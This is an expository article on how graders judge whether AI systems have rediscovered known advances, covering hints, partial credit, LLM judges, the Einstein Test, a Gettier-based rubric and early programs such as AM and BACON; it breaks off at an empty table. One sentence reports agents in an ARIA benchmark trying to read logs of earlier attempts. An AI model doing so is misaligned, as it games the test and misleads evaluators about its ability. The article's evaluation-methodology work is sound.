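# Judging whether an AI system has rediscovered a known advance: hints, partial credit and hindsight bias

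## What the grader of a rediscovery test has to decide

A rediscovery test checks whether an AI system can reach a known advance that the testers have kept from it. The advance may be a law of physics, a chemical mechanism or a philosophical argument. Such tests are practical because experts may need years to find out whether a new proposal is right, whereas a tester who asks for a theory from 1858 can look up the answer. Programmers began testing discovery programs this way in the 1970s. Researchers now do the same with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from large collections of writing.

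The tester chooses the advance, withholds it from the system, writes a prompt, collects the outputs, compares them with a written statement of the advance and reports how often they match. Suppose the advance is natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace made public in 1858. A tester could train a model only on older texts, ask it why neighbouring islands have similar but distinct birds, collect twenty answers and count those that contain the theory. One answer might say that weak birds die young and strong ones live to breed. Anyone who knows Darwin's theory will be reminded of it. But the answer leaves out inheritance, and unless the survivors pass on what helped them, the next generation of birds is no different from the last. Whoever grades the answer has to decide whether it counts, and the published success rate depends on many such decisions.

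The examples in this table all use natural selection, and the figures in them are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery test | A test that asks a system to reach a known advance it has not seen | A model trained on texts from before 1858 has to explain the origin of species |
| Target advance | The known result, theory or argument that the system is meant to reach | Natural selection |
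| Reference statement | The written version of the target advance with which the grader compares outputs | "Inherited differences that help survival spread, and so species change" |
| Hint | Anything in the prompt, data or follow-up questions that raises the chance of success and that the original discoverer did not have | A prompt that asks how competition for food could turn one species into two |
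| Hint gain | The success rate with a given hint minus the rate without it | 60% with that prompt, 25% with a neutral one: 35 percentage points |
| Near-miss | An output that has part of the target advance but lacks a component it needs | The strong survive, with no word on inheritance |
| Reformulation | An output that states the target advance in different terms without loss of content | An account of lineages "filtered" by their surroundings that covers every component |
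| Partial credit | A score between failure and full rediscovery | Half a point for two components out of four |
| Rubric | A list, fixed in advance, of the components an output must contain and how each scores | Variation, inheritance, unequal survival, change of species: a quarter point each |
| LLM judge | A large language model that scores another system's outputs | A second model reads each answer beside the reference statement and replies "match" or "no match" |
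| Hindsight bias | The tendency of people who know an answer to find it more predictable, or more visible in the evidence, than others do | A biologist reads "nature removes the unfit" as the whole theory |
| Blinding to source | Hiding from the grader which system or person produced an output | Unlabelled model answers mixed with essays by students |
| Blinding to the answer | Hiding from the grader what the target advance is | A reader summarises each answer without knowing that the test concerns Darwin |
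| Decoy control | Scoring outputs against wrong reference statements as well as the right one | The grader also looks for Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit acquired traits |
| False-credit rate | The share of outputs without the target advance that a grader counts as rediscoveries | The grader accepts 6 of 40 answers that lack the theory: 15% |
| pass@k | The probability that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds | With independent attempts that each succeed 10% of the time, pass@10 is 65% |

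A grader gives false credit by accepting an output that lacks the target advance, and misses credit by rejecting an output that contains it, often because the output restates the advance in unfamiliar vocabulary. When true rediscoveries are rare, false credits can outnumber missed ones even if the false-credit rate is low. Suppose 10 of 200 outputs contain the advance. A grader who recognises 8 of those 10 and wrongly accepts 19 of the other 190 has a false-credit rate of 10%, but reports 27 rediscoveries, 19 of them mistaken. The reported rediscovery rate is then 13.5%, while the true rate is 5%.

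### What the system already had

Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, carried out all the steps of a rediscovery test on a large scale. They collected the titles of 879 recent papers from a machine learning conference and five Nature journals, and could evaluate 643 of them. For each one, they withheld the paper and gave a model the titles and abstracts of the earlier works the paper cited, under neutral labels such as "ref-001". The model had to produce five distinct hypotheses, and an LLM judge compared each one with the withheld paper's title and abstract. For seven models working alone, the match rate (the share of hypotheses the judge accepted) ranged from 3.4% to 15.0%.

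Even in this careful design, the bibliography is a hint by the definition above. The discoverers had to find those works among thousands of others, and chose them for the bibliography only after they had the idea. The bibliography is a smaller hint than the hand-picked lists of inspirations that some other benchmarks supply, but its size can't be determined from the match rate.

Withholding the target is difficult because a language model may have seen it during training, and a date limit on the documents it can look up does not prevent that. Chen and colleagues therefore looked separately at 236 papers that became public only after the latest knowledge cutoff of any model they tested. Their strongest set-up, a tournament between the hypotheses of four models, had a mean match rate of 31.1% on these papers, compared with 36.0% on all papers. Memory does not seem to explain most of the successes,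 though the gap suggests it may explain some.

*IdeaScientist* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents that propose research ideas, reports a more direct check. The researchers gave each of five models only the titles of ten target papers, since the abstracts would have given away the content, and asked what the papers contained. No model could describe any of them. The researchers don't treat this as proof that the models didn't know the ideas, and they are right, because a model could have learned an idea without connecting it to a title.

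Other groups train models from scratch on old texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models with questions about 2,344 dated historical events and treats a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign of leakage. The check only works if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, since a model that remembers nothing would also pass. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, relays a report in Nature of leakage in a model that was meant to know nothing after 1930 but sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. The difficulties listed there include misdated documents and digitisation errors.

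Information can also leak while the test runs. ARIA (2026), the British government's research funding agency, ran a benchmark in which AI agents had to work out the rules of a simulated world. When logs of earlier attempts were visible, some agents tried to read them.

### What the prompt gave away

The person writing the prompt knows the intended answer, and including a single name may be enough to help the model reach it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model had to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation (Einstein's theory versus Lorentz's, for example). Over 60 trials, the model chose correctly 87% of the time when the text kept the real names. When the researchers replaced every identifying name but kept the statistics, accuracy fell to 48%, close to the 50% expected from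 guessing.

This multiple-choice task falls well short of a rediscovery test, but the 39-point difference can be interpreted like the gain from a hint. Most obviously, the model may have recognised famous episodes. But accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on two control episodes the researchers had constructed, so the names may have helped in some way besides letting the model recall the history. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because each episode had just twelve repeats.

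Disguising the problem makes the discovery harder to recognize. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues did this in *AInstein*, rewriting landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the technical terms of their fields. But the person or program that rewrites the problem knows the solution and chooses which features to keep. If the rewriter keeps only the relevant ones, part of the discoverer's work is already done.

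### What counts as the same idea, and which output counts

A reference statement can be too broad or too narrow. For natural selection, "species change over time" is too broad because Lamarck's theory would pass, while requiring the phrase "natural selection" is too narrow because a complete account in other words would fail. Chen and colleagues used titles and abstracts, which are convenient and not written by the testers. But abstracts vary in detail, and a vague one is presumably easier to match.

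A rubric makes the decision more explicit. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the main finding of each source paper into sub-discoveries, so readers can see which parts an output contained. Someone still has to decide whether the parts are equally important, and whether an output with all but one of them is close to the advance or has missed its point. Historians of science, who distinguish several degrees of anticipation, face the same difficulty when they judge human precursors.

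The number of attempts also matters. In one of its benchmarks, ARIA ran each model three times in each simulated world and reported the best run. In another, it ran 50 attempts per configuration to measure the average and the spread. A best-of-three score shows what a system can do when someone can recognise its best attempt, but in a real search for a new theory there may be no one who can.

The same outputs can give very different match rates, depending on how the tester counts. If exactly one of a model's five hypotheses matched for every paper, 20% of its hypotheses would match, but a tester who asked only whether any of the five matched would report 100%. In Chen and colleagues' tournament, four models wrote twenty hypotheses per paper, reviewed one another's work and selected five without seeing the target. The tournament's match rate was 2.4 times that of the best single model under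 a comparable panel of judges. Chen and colleagues credit the pipeline as a whole and leave controls with equal numbers of candidates for later work.

The judges also disagreed, with the Claude and GPT models consistently more permissive than Kimi and GLM on the hypotheses that won the tournament. Any match rate therefore depends partly on the judge. This could matter a great deal for the single models, whose match rates were 3.4% to 15.0%. A judge with a false-credit rate of 10% would produce a match rate in that range even if no outputs really matched. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but readers need to know the false-credit rate to rule it out.

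### The Einstein Test

The best-known proposals of this kind concern Einstein. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, by asking whether a system could produce general relativity from the information Einstein had (TIME, 2025). *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses a version with a knowledge cutoff of 1910, and in it Hassabis says, "For now, the answer is clearly no." In New Delhi in February 2026, he gave the cutoff as 1911 and said that finding the right question is much harder than solving it (Hindustan Times, *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*).

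That one year matters because in 1911 Einstein published a calculation of how gravity bends light. He had formulated the equivalence principle, the starting point of general relativity, in 1907. A collection of texts that includes 1911 therefore contains a good part of the question. Einstein had those papers too, so they are not hints in the sense used here, but including them makes this less a test of finding questions. Instead of old texts, Thomas Wolf's 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* suggests using a recent discovery that a model should not yet know.

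David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld turned the idea into a procedure, the Einstein Test, in Communications of the ACM in May 2026. The developers first submit the system's architecture, specification and training procedures to a testing team. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen, and supplies a curated dataset containing all the knowledge that preceded the breakthrough and none that followed. The system may train on this dataset and consult it during the test. The testing team provides some initial guidance towards the problems scientists of the period faced. A model trained only on text from before 1900 has since attempted a similar test.

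A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. When the system asks for experimental data, the team provides them if they existed at the time or if scientists could then have obtained them. If the experiment was beyond the techniques of the period, the team replies that it is not feasible. The system may then design another approach, and the team must arrange for it to be carried out. The run ends when the system announces success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. To succeed, it must produce a solution "formally equivalent to, or superseding" the historical one.

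Benrimoh and colleagues warn that the initial guidance could become an inadvertent "guiding hand" by pointing to information whose importance is clear only in hindsight. Their own example has this problem. To test for the rediscovery of special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation was a consequence of Einstein's 1905 theory, and physicists didn't measure it until 1938, so a prompt that mentions it gives away part of the answer. The research assistants also know which experiments turned out to matter, and their replies could reveal this.

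A written record would at least reveal such help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review, recommends that researchers who test AI on unsolved problems fix and record the question, the available information and the human contributions before anyone knows the result. The same rule would suit the Einstein Test. The review also argues that rediscovering a known result can be evidence of competence but does not establish creativity, partly because the target may have leaked into the training data or the design of the test.

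Benrimoh and colleagues describe their criterion as clear and falsifiable: the system either reproduces the breakthrough or it does not. But they leave historians, AI experts and leading scientists to agree on, among other matters, how to decide whether the system has reproduced it. They also leave open how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce to pass. Until someone settles these points, two competent panels could reach opposite verdicts on the same output.

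"Formally equivalent" is clearest in mathematics and software. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a model forget a result and everything that leads to it, then having the model derive the result again from basic axioms or tools. A proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof) or a hidden set of software tests would determine whether it had succeeded. The term is less clear in physics. Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, after Henri Poincaré corrected it in 1905, had the same transformation equations as special relativity and gave the same predictions. A checker that compared only equations would accept it as equivalent, even though Einstein's advance was largely to drop the ether and rethink time.

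There is no formal check for whether two philosophical arguments are equivalent, because their premises are sentences in ordinary language whose meaning is often part of the dispute. Anyone who translates the arguments into logical notation to compare them has to decide, while translating, whether they are the same.

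## How historians credit precursors, and what this means for philosophy

Historians of science often have to decide whether an old text already contains a later discovery. They rarely have a formal check either, so their practice is the nearest precedent for grading a model's philosophical answers. In 1860, Charles Darwin publicly acknowledged that Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, had anticipated natural selection in an 1831 book on timber for ships. The historian Peter Bowler has argued that Matthew doesn't deserve the credit Darwin gets, because he did nothing to develop the idea. Both can be right, since Matthew could have stated the idea first without developing it.

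A rediscovery test can use only part of this practice. Influence is irrelevant because a model's output in a test can't persuade a generation of biologists. But a grader can check whether the output draws consequences from an idea or only mentions it.

### Merton's scale

The American sociologist Robert Merton distinguished degrees of precedence in "On the History and Systematics of Sociological Theory", the opening chapter of the 1968 edition of his *Social Theory and Social Structure*. The degree depends on how much the earlier and later ideas overlap and how many of the same implications both people drew.

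- In a **rediscovery**, the later idea is substantively identical or functionally equivalent to the earlier one, and the later person did not know of it.
- In an **anticipation**, the earlier formulation overlaps with the later one, but its author did not concentrate on the same implications or work them out.
- In an **adumbration**, the earlier formulation only dimly resembles the later one, and its author drew practically none of the specific implications.

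The scale also applies to model outputs, although a model's vague text comes after the advance instead of before it. The complete account of "filtered" lineages would count as a rediscovery of natural selection. The answer about weak birds dying young would be an anticipation at best, and a remark that nature is harsh would be an adumbration.

Merton did not think it was easy to establish that two discoveries were identical, even in mathematics. He cited a comparison of the non-Euclidean geometries that János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed independently. The comparison divided their shared conception into nine main components and found that Lobachevsky had developed five of them more fully. This is in effect a rubric, and it leaves open how much two people's development of an idea can differ if they are to count as having made the same discovery.

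Independent rediscovery is common among humans. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) pointed to thousands of recorded cases in which scientists working separately made similar discoveries, sometimes years apart. Scholars had also repeatedly rediscovered the fact that this happens. A standard for rediscovery that no independently produced text could meet would therefore be useless.

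Merton was more worried about loose standards. He used the term "adumbrationism" for the deliberate search for earlier versions of an idea, which at its worst treats the faintest resemblance as virtual identity. The searcher starts with the finished idea and looks through old texts for sentences that fit it. Merton thought some people did this to show that nothing is new, and others out of hostility to the recent discoverer. A grader who reads two hundred outputs with the reference statement at hand is in a similar position, even without these motives. Later experiments on hindsight bias address how strongly knowing the answer affects such readers.

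Merton explained the difference between stating an idea and discovering it by quoting the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead: "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." Molinsky's *Quotations in Context* traces the remark to a 1916 address on the organisation of thought. Merton added that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan had made much the same observation half a century earlier.

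A grader can apply Whitehead's distinction by checking whether an output says what follows from the idea. Someone who has grasped an idea can usually do this, whereas a reader can find a suggestive sentence in a text whose author saw nothing special in it. Short outputs are hard to judge this way, because the model may have had no room to continue. A tester could reply to every output, good or bad, with the same request to say what follows, since a request tailored to the promising ones would be a hint.

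### Kuhn on energy conservation

A close reading may cast doubt on even a famous list of co-discoverers. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, examined one such list in his 1959 essay "Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery". Energy conservation is the principle that energy can change form while its total amount stays the same. Historians usually credit it to Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludwig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz, who published between 1842 and 1847. Kuhn counted eight more people who had grasped essential parts of the idea around that time.

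When Kuhn compared what the twelve had written, he found that no two had said the same thing. Sadi Carnot and Marc Séguin dealt only with heat and mechanical work. Friedrich Mohr and William Grove announced a universal principle but left it unclear what quantity was supposed to be conserved. Even Mayer's 1842 paper and Joule's 1843 paper overlapped only in part, and Kuhn thought their theories came to cover substantially the same ground only through what they published over the next few years. Joule himself insisted that his discovery was different from Mayer's, and Kuhn did not think vanity was the only reason.

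Kuhn observed that some of these papers resemble one another only in skilfully chosen excerpts. A diagram of the passages they share would look like an unfinished crossword. Readers can tell that all twelve were writing about the same aspect of nature only because they know the later theory.

This creates a problem for partial credit. Suppose a rubric gives one point for a measurable quantity and another for a principle that covers all of nature. Carnot would get a point for the quantity and Mohr a point for the principle, so their scores would be equal even though they had different halves of the idea. A tester who pooled their texts would find a complete theory that neither of them held. Pooling twenty outputs from one model can lead to the same mistake, so a rediscovery has to be complete within a single output.

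Historians have disputed other parts of Kuhn's account. *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference abstract, calls the essay "as flawed as it was insightful", enlarges the group from 12 pioneers to 20 and proposes different factors that led them to the idea. Enlarging the group does not by itself weaken Kuhn's observation that its members said different things. Bowler and Morus (2020) ask what it means to "discover" a theoretical generalisation, since some of the supposed discoverers doubted that energy existed in nature.

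Merton knew of Kuhn's finding and drew a milder conclusion. He noted that historians generally loosen their criteria somewhat and still call energy conservation a multiple discovery. Loosening the criteria seems reasonable for a historian who wants to know why so many people were working on similar problems in the 1840s. But it would be a poor basis for an AI system's success rate, because a tester could raise the rate by loosening the criteria after reading the outputs.

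Kuhn returned to the problem in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book on scientific revolutions, using the rival claims to have discovered oxygen as his example. Joseph Priestley collected the gas but understood it as air with less phlogiston, the substance chemists then believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as a distinct component of air but continued to believe it contained a principle of acidity. Kuhn remarked that if having the gas in a bottle were enough, everyone who ever bottled ordinary air would have discovered oxygen. Requiring a correct theory would rule out Lavoisier too. A reference statement for "the discovery of oxygen" must specify which of these achievements it refers to.

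### Gettier's argument and two precursors

In philosophy, the grader has only the argument to judge, with no physical evidence such as a collected gas. Edmund Gettier's three-page paper of 1963, "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?", is a convenient target advance because it is short and most philosophers accept its conclusion. Gettier attacked the view that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. He cited versions of this definition by A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm from the 1950s.

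Gettier began with two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, they are also justified in believing the second.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, because the company's president told him so, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith doesn't know that he will get the job himself, or that he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he does not know that it is true, because his evidence was about Jones's coins and the belief is true because of his own. Gettier concluded that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge.

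The argument therefore consists of a case, an explanation of why the person in it lacks knowledge, and the use of that case as an objection to the definition.

Bertrand Russell came close to identifying justified true beliefs that are not knowledge in *Human Knowledge* (1948). He described a man who looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is going, and happens to do so at the moment when it shows the right time. The man's belief about the time is true, but he doesn't know the time. Russell used this example to show that true belief alone is not knowledge, and he gave another with the same purpose, in which an optimist buys a lottery ticket, is certain of winning and wins. The optimist has no justification at all, so Russell was not singling out beliefs that are justified but still fall short of knowledge.

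Russell also considered whether adding sound evidence would complete the definition, and concluded that it would not, because evidence rests on facts and principles that a person must already know in some other way, which leads to a circle or an endless regress. Within about a page, he discussed the clock, a case very like Gettier's, and rejected a definition very like the one Gettier targeted, but he did not use the clock to argue against the definition.

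Russell's earlier *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) is closer to Gettier in one respect. In it, a man correctly believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with a B, but only because he thinks it was Balfour, when it was Campbell-Bannerman. Russell concluded that a true belief is not knowledge when a person deduces it from a false one, which is nearly Gettier's diagnosis. He did not say that the man had good grounds for his mistake.

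The other precursor is much older. Dharmottara, an eighth-century Buddhist philosopher, described a traveller looking for water who sees a mirage in a valley. When he reaches the spot, he finds real water hidden under a rock. Dharmottara denied that the traveller had known there was water there, since what he had seen was not what he found. Dharmottara was commenting on Dharmakīrti, who tied knowledge to awareness that does not mislead a person who acts on it. The traveller found water by acting on what he saw, so successful action cannot be enough for knowledge.

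| | The case | The diagnosis | The use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gettier, 1963 | Complete | Complete: the evidence does not concern what makes the belief true | Complete: justified true belief is not sufficient |
| Russell's clock, 1948 | In part: Russell gives the man no stated reason to trust the clock | In part: the man "happens" to look at the right moment | In part: against true belief alone |
| Dharmottara's mirage | In part: the traveller relies on his eyes, but justification is not a separate condition | Complete: he did not see the water he found | In part: against success in action as the test of knowledge |

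On Merton's scale, both are anticipations. Neither author's formulation is vague enough for an adumbration, and neither drew Gettier's conclusion.

Scholars differ over how much credit this deserves. Israel Scheffler drew attention to Russell's clock in *Conditions of Knowledge* (1965), and philosophers now routinely teach it as a Gettier case. They usually add that the clock had always been reliable, which supplies the justification Russell left out. Jonathan Stoltz, who has examined possible Gettier cases in Indian and Tibetan philosophy, stresses that Buddhist epistemologists were analysing episodes of awareness and had no close counterpart to the justification condition. If he is right, the mirage becomes an objection to justified true belief only when a modern reader interprets it that way.

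The precursors can also be defended, because they may have had few explicit statements of the justified-true-belief definition to refute. Alvin Plantinga observed in *Warrant: The Current Debate* (1993) that such statements are hard to find before Gettier, and Julien Dutant has since argued that the definition's status as the traditional view is a legend. Russell wrote eight years before Ayer published his version, so he could hardly have refuted it. This is a good reason not to think less of Russell, but his text still lacks the conclusion. The same defence would not apply to a model trained on Ayer's and Chisholm's statements of the definition.

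### A rubric, and four invented answers

The table's columns can serve as a rubric, with two points for each component.

| Component | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A belief that is true and well supported, and that the output says is not knowledge | The reader has to supply one of these features | No such belief |
| Diagnosis | The support for the belief is unconnected with what makes it true | Luck or coincidence, without an explanation | No relevant diagnosis |
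| Use | True, well-supported belief is not sufficient for knowledge | An objection to a different definition, or a different objection to this one | No conclusion about what knowledge is |

To count as a rediscovery, an output needs two points for the case, two for the use and at least one for the diagnosis. The standard for the diagnosis is lower because Gettier explained only why Smith lacked knowledge in each case and offered no general theory. Later philosophers developed the idea of "epistemic luck", so a reference statement containing that phrase would require more than Gettier wrote. A stricter rubric could add his two assumptions as separate components, but a repaired version of Russell's clock works without any deduction, which suggests that the assumptions are not essential.

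Gettier's title would be a poor prompt, because it names the definition and suggests that something is wrong with it. Suppose a tester instead asks, "What does it take for a person to know something?" The four answers below are invented.

| Invented output | Case | Diagnosis | Use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A careful harbour master tells a merchant that the *Aurora* docked today, so the merchant concludes that a ship has docked. The harbour master misread an old entry, but another ship came in unnoticed at noon. The merchant is right and had every reason for his opinion, yet his reasons have nothing to do with the ship at the quay. He does not know. Being right with good reason is less than knowing." | 2 | 2 | 2 | Rediscovery, as a full reformulation |
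| "A cook hears the kettle whistle, as it does every morning, and concludes that the water has boiled. It has, but the whistle is broken and she heard the parrot. She did not really know. Cooks should look as well as listen." | 2 | 2 | 0 | Near-miss: a case without the conclusion |
| "Fortune has a larger share in our opinions than we admit. Many who turn out to be right were only lucky, and the wise are slow to claim knowledge." | 0 | 1 | 0 | Adumbration: a vague doubt about luck |
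| "A nervous pupil gives the right date for a battle and thinks he is guessing, though he learned it last year. He knows the date without believing it. So knowledge cannot be a kind of well-supported true belief." | 0 | 0 | 1 | A different objection |

In the harbour answer, "had every reason for his opinion" means that the belief was justified, and the merchant's reasoning has the same structure as Smith's. A judge that looked for familiar vocabulary might still reject the answer because it never uses the words "justified" or "belief".

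The kettle answer is the hardest to grade. Anyone who accepts that the cook was right, had good grounds and still didn't know can see at once that the definition fails, so a generous grader might say the answer already contains that conclusion. Russell's clock is a reason to be stricter. It needed one extra detail and the same short step, and Russell did not take that step even though he was looking for a definition of knowledge at the time. The step looks trivial mainly to people who have read Gettier. A tester could fairly record the kettle answer as a strong near-miss and ask what follows from it, provided the tester asks the same question about the other three.

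The answer about fortune would probably remind a philosopher of Gettier, but it would fit an essay on modesty or gambling just as well. A decoy control could reveal this problem by having a grader compare the same text with a different argument, such as the sceptical argument that nobody knows anything. If the grader finds a match there too, the match with Gettier is weak evidence that the system rediscovered his point.

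The pupil answer is a respectable argument that knowledge does not require belief, and Colin Radford published a version of it in 1966. Gettier argued instead that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. A grader whose reference statement said only "an objection to the justified-true-belief definition" would wrongly accept the pupil answer.

Total scores hide most of this. The pupil answer and the answer about fortune both score 1 out of 6, though one is an argument and the other a platitude. Dharmottara's mirage and the kettle answer both score 4, but for different combinations of components. Benchmarks often need a single number, but it should come with the component scores.

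### Why philosophical ability is hard to check

The rubric can establish that an output contains Gettier's argument, but not that the argument is correct. In a 2003 paper, Brian Weatherson defended the possibility that knowledge is justified true belief after all and that common intuitions about Gettier's cases are mistaken. An advantage of using a known target is that a tester can give credit for rediscovery without settling that dispute.

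Nobody has such a target for new philosophical work. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, compares philosophy with other fields where evidence is scarce. People can't yet check a forecast about the distant future, for example, but they can check how well the same forecaster did on shorter-term or older questions. Philosophy, and especially ethics, offers no such empirical feedback. Philosophers sometimes reach a consensus, but the consensus may be wrong. Carlsmith also thinks that some philosophical questions may have no objectively correct answer, in which case the standard would depend partly on how humans happen to reason.

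*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, is more hopeful about graders. It agrees that philosophical answers are mostly unverifiable, but argues that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers could therefore grade AI systems on how well they reason instead of on whether they reach the grader's preferred answer. The post concedes that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

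Grading for competence and grading for rediscovery can give opposite results. The pupil answer might earn a good mark for reasoning but should still fail as a rediscovery of Gettier's argument. A model could also pass the rediscovery test by repeating a memorised argument that it couldn't defend against a simple objection. So success on known arguments is weak evidence about the quality of a system's new ones, and failure to reach a particular argument doesn't show that the system reasons badly.

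Bentham's Bulldog also describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to train systems with different approaches to reasoning, see which approach does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust that approach on philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this might not work, because philosophy may require different skills or starting intuitions. Rediscovery tests on philosophical arguments could in principle provide a partial check, since they at least involve philosophical material.

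Some philosophical advances are easier to test. For example, Gustaf Arrhenius's impossibility theorems in population ethics show that certain plausible principles cannot all be true. Software can check a formal proof of such a theorem, but someone still has to decide whether a model's principles are the same as Arrhenius's, because a small change in one could make the result trivial.

No published rediscovery test appears to have used a philosophical advance as its target. Gettier's argument would be difficult to withhold from a current model, since discussions of it appear throughout six decades of philosophy, often without his name. A model trained only on texts from before 1963 would avoid that problem, and those texts could fairly include Russell's clock example, which was available to Gettier too. Moving the cutoff back to 1947 would remove the example, but also the definitions by Ayer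 and Chisholm that Gettier set out to refute.

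## Early discovery programs and the critics who re-examined them

The discovery programs of the 1970s and 1980s were not trained on text, so they could not have reproduced the answers from it. Any help they had came from the people who wrote their rules, prepared their data and interpreted their output. Critics of two of these programs, AM and BACON, argued that this help was considerable.

### AM's route to the prime numbers

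Douglas Lenat completed AM in 1976 as his doctoral project at Stanford. The program looked for interesting mathematical concepts and conjectures but did not prove anything. In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat (1977) reported that AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next.

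AM kept a list of small tasks, ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them. A typical task was to generalise the primes because they had proved useful. AM took the top task, ran the heuristics that applied to it, and added any new concepts and tasks that resulted. It made new concepts by specialising, generalising or combining old ones, and other heuristics then scored them for usefulness and "interestingness". Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, point out that AM used its heuristics mainly to evaluate concepts, not to create them.

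AM reached the primes through a short chain of tasks. Once it had multiplication, it ran the operation backwards to get the divisors of a number. Following a heuristic to look at extreme cases, it then collected the numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). AM later conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and it also reached Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

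Lenat reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour, along with theorems such as unique factorisation, though AM had only found patterns in examples and had not proved them. Lenat acknowledged that most of the other concepts AM developed were already known or worthless. One operation, for example, tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a set. Anyone who knows number theory can pick the primes out of such output at once, so a list of AM's successes is weak evidence of how well the program itself could tell good concepts from bad.

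Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, compared Lenat's claims with his description of the program. They accepted that AM's performance was impressive but found its techniques "somewhat obscure". They also saw a wider problem in AI research. Readers would take a program's success as support for the written theory of how it worked that was published with it, even though the theory might not match the program in detail. They complained that some writers played down or even concealed the mismatch.

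This matters for AM because the credit it deserves for a rediscovery depends on the rules that produced it. AM deserves some credit for finding the primes if it used a general rule such as "look at extreme cases", but none if the programmer wrote the rule with the primes in mind. Readers can't judge this without knowing exactly which rules ran.

Lenat offered his own explanation in the same issue of the journal, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, written with John Seely Brown. Lenat and Brown attributed much of AM's success to how it represented concepts. AM stored them as short programs in Lisp, a programming language built around lists, and made new concepts by changing those programs slightly. Lisp is close to elementary mathematics, so a small change to a Lisp program often produced another concept that made mathematical sense.

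One example is the test for whether two lists are equal. The Lisp version compares the first items and then applies the same test to the rest of each list. AM deleted the comparison of first items, which left only a check that both lists run out at the same time. The lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) fail the original test but pass the new one, because they have the same length. Deleting part of the definition therefore brought AM close to the idea of number.

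Lenat's next program, Eurisko, provides some evidence for this explanation. He wanted it to discover new heuristics by the same method, but this was much harder than he had expected. A heuristic written directly in Lisp is a long program, and a small change to it usually produces nonsense. Lenat made progress only after he designed a new language for heuristics, in which small changes again tended to produce something meaningful. So a good part of AM's success came from Lenat's choice of representation, and he had not realised at first how much it contributed.

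Lenat and Brown also asked "where the meaning really resides" in a program's concepts. AM had a definition of the numbers with exactly two divisors, but a person recognised these as the primes and gave them that name. A reader who sees the word "primes" in the output thinks of what mathematicians know about them, whereas AM had only its definition, some examples and a few conjectures. Still, AM does reasonably well by the standard that separates stating an idea from discovering it, because it used the primes in further conjectures.

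The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" for AI because nobody had run follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, gave Lenat more credit for trying to explain AM's problems, since researchers usually abandoned such projects after a few examples. Lenat and Brown's explanation is plausible, but they gave it after the fact. A stronger test would be to remove heuristics one at a time, or store the same concepts in a different language, and see whether AM still produces the primes.

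### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON was a series of programs that looked for laws in tables of numbers. Pat Langley began the project in the late 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a pioneer of AI, wanted to show that discovery needs no special faculty. He argued in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that scientists make discoveries through ordinary problem solving.

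To find a law relating two quantities, BACON used three rules, which Langley and Zytkow set out:

- If one quantity rises as the other rises, compute their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as the other falls, compute their product.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

BACON treated each new ratio or product as another column of data, so it could apply the rules again to its own results.

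*Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) shows how the program BACON.4 recovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P). Here are the paper's figures, slightly rounded, with distances as multiples of the Earth's and periods in days.

| Planet | D | P | D/P × 1,000 | D²/P × 1,000 | D³/P² × 1,000,000 |
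|---|---|---|---|---|---|
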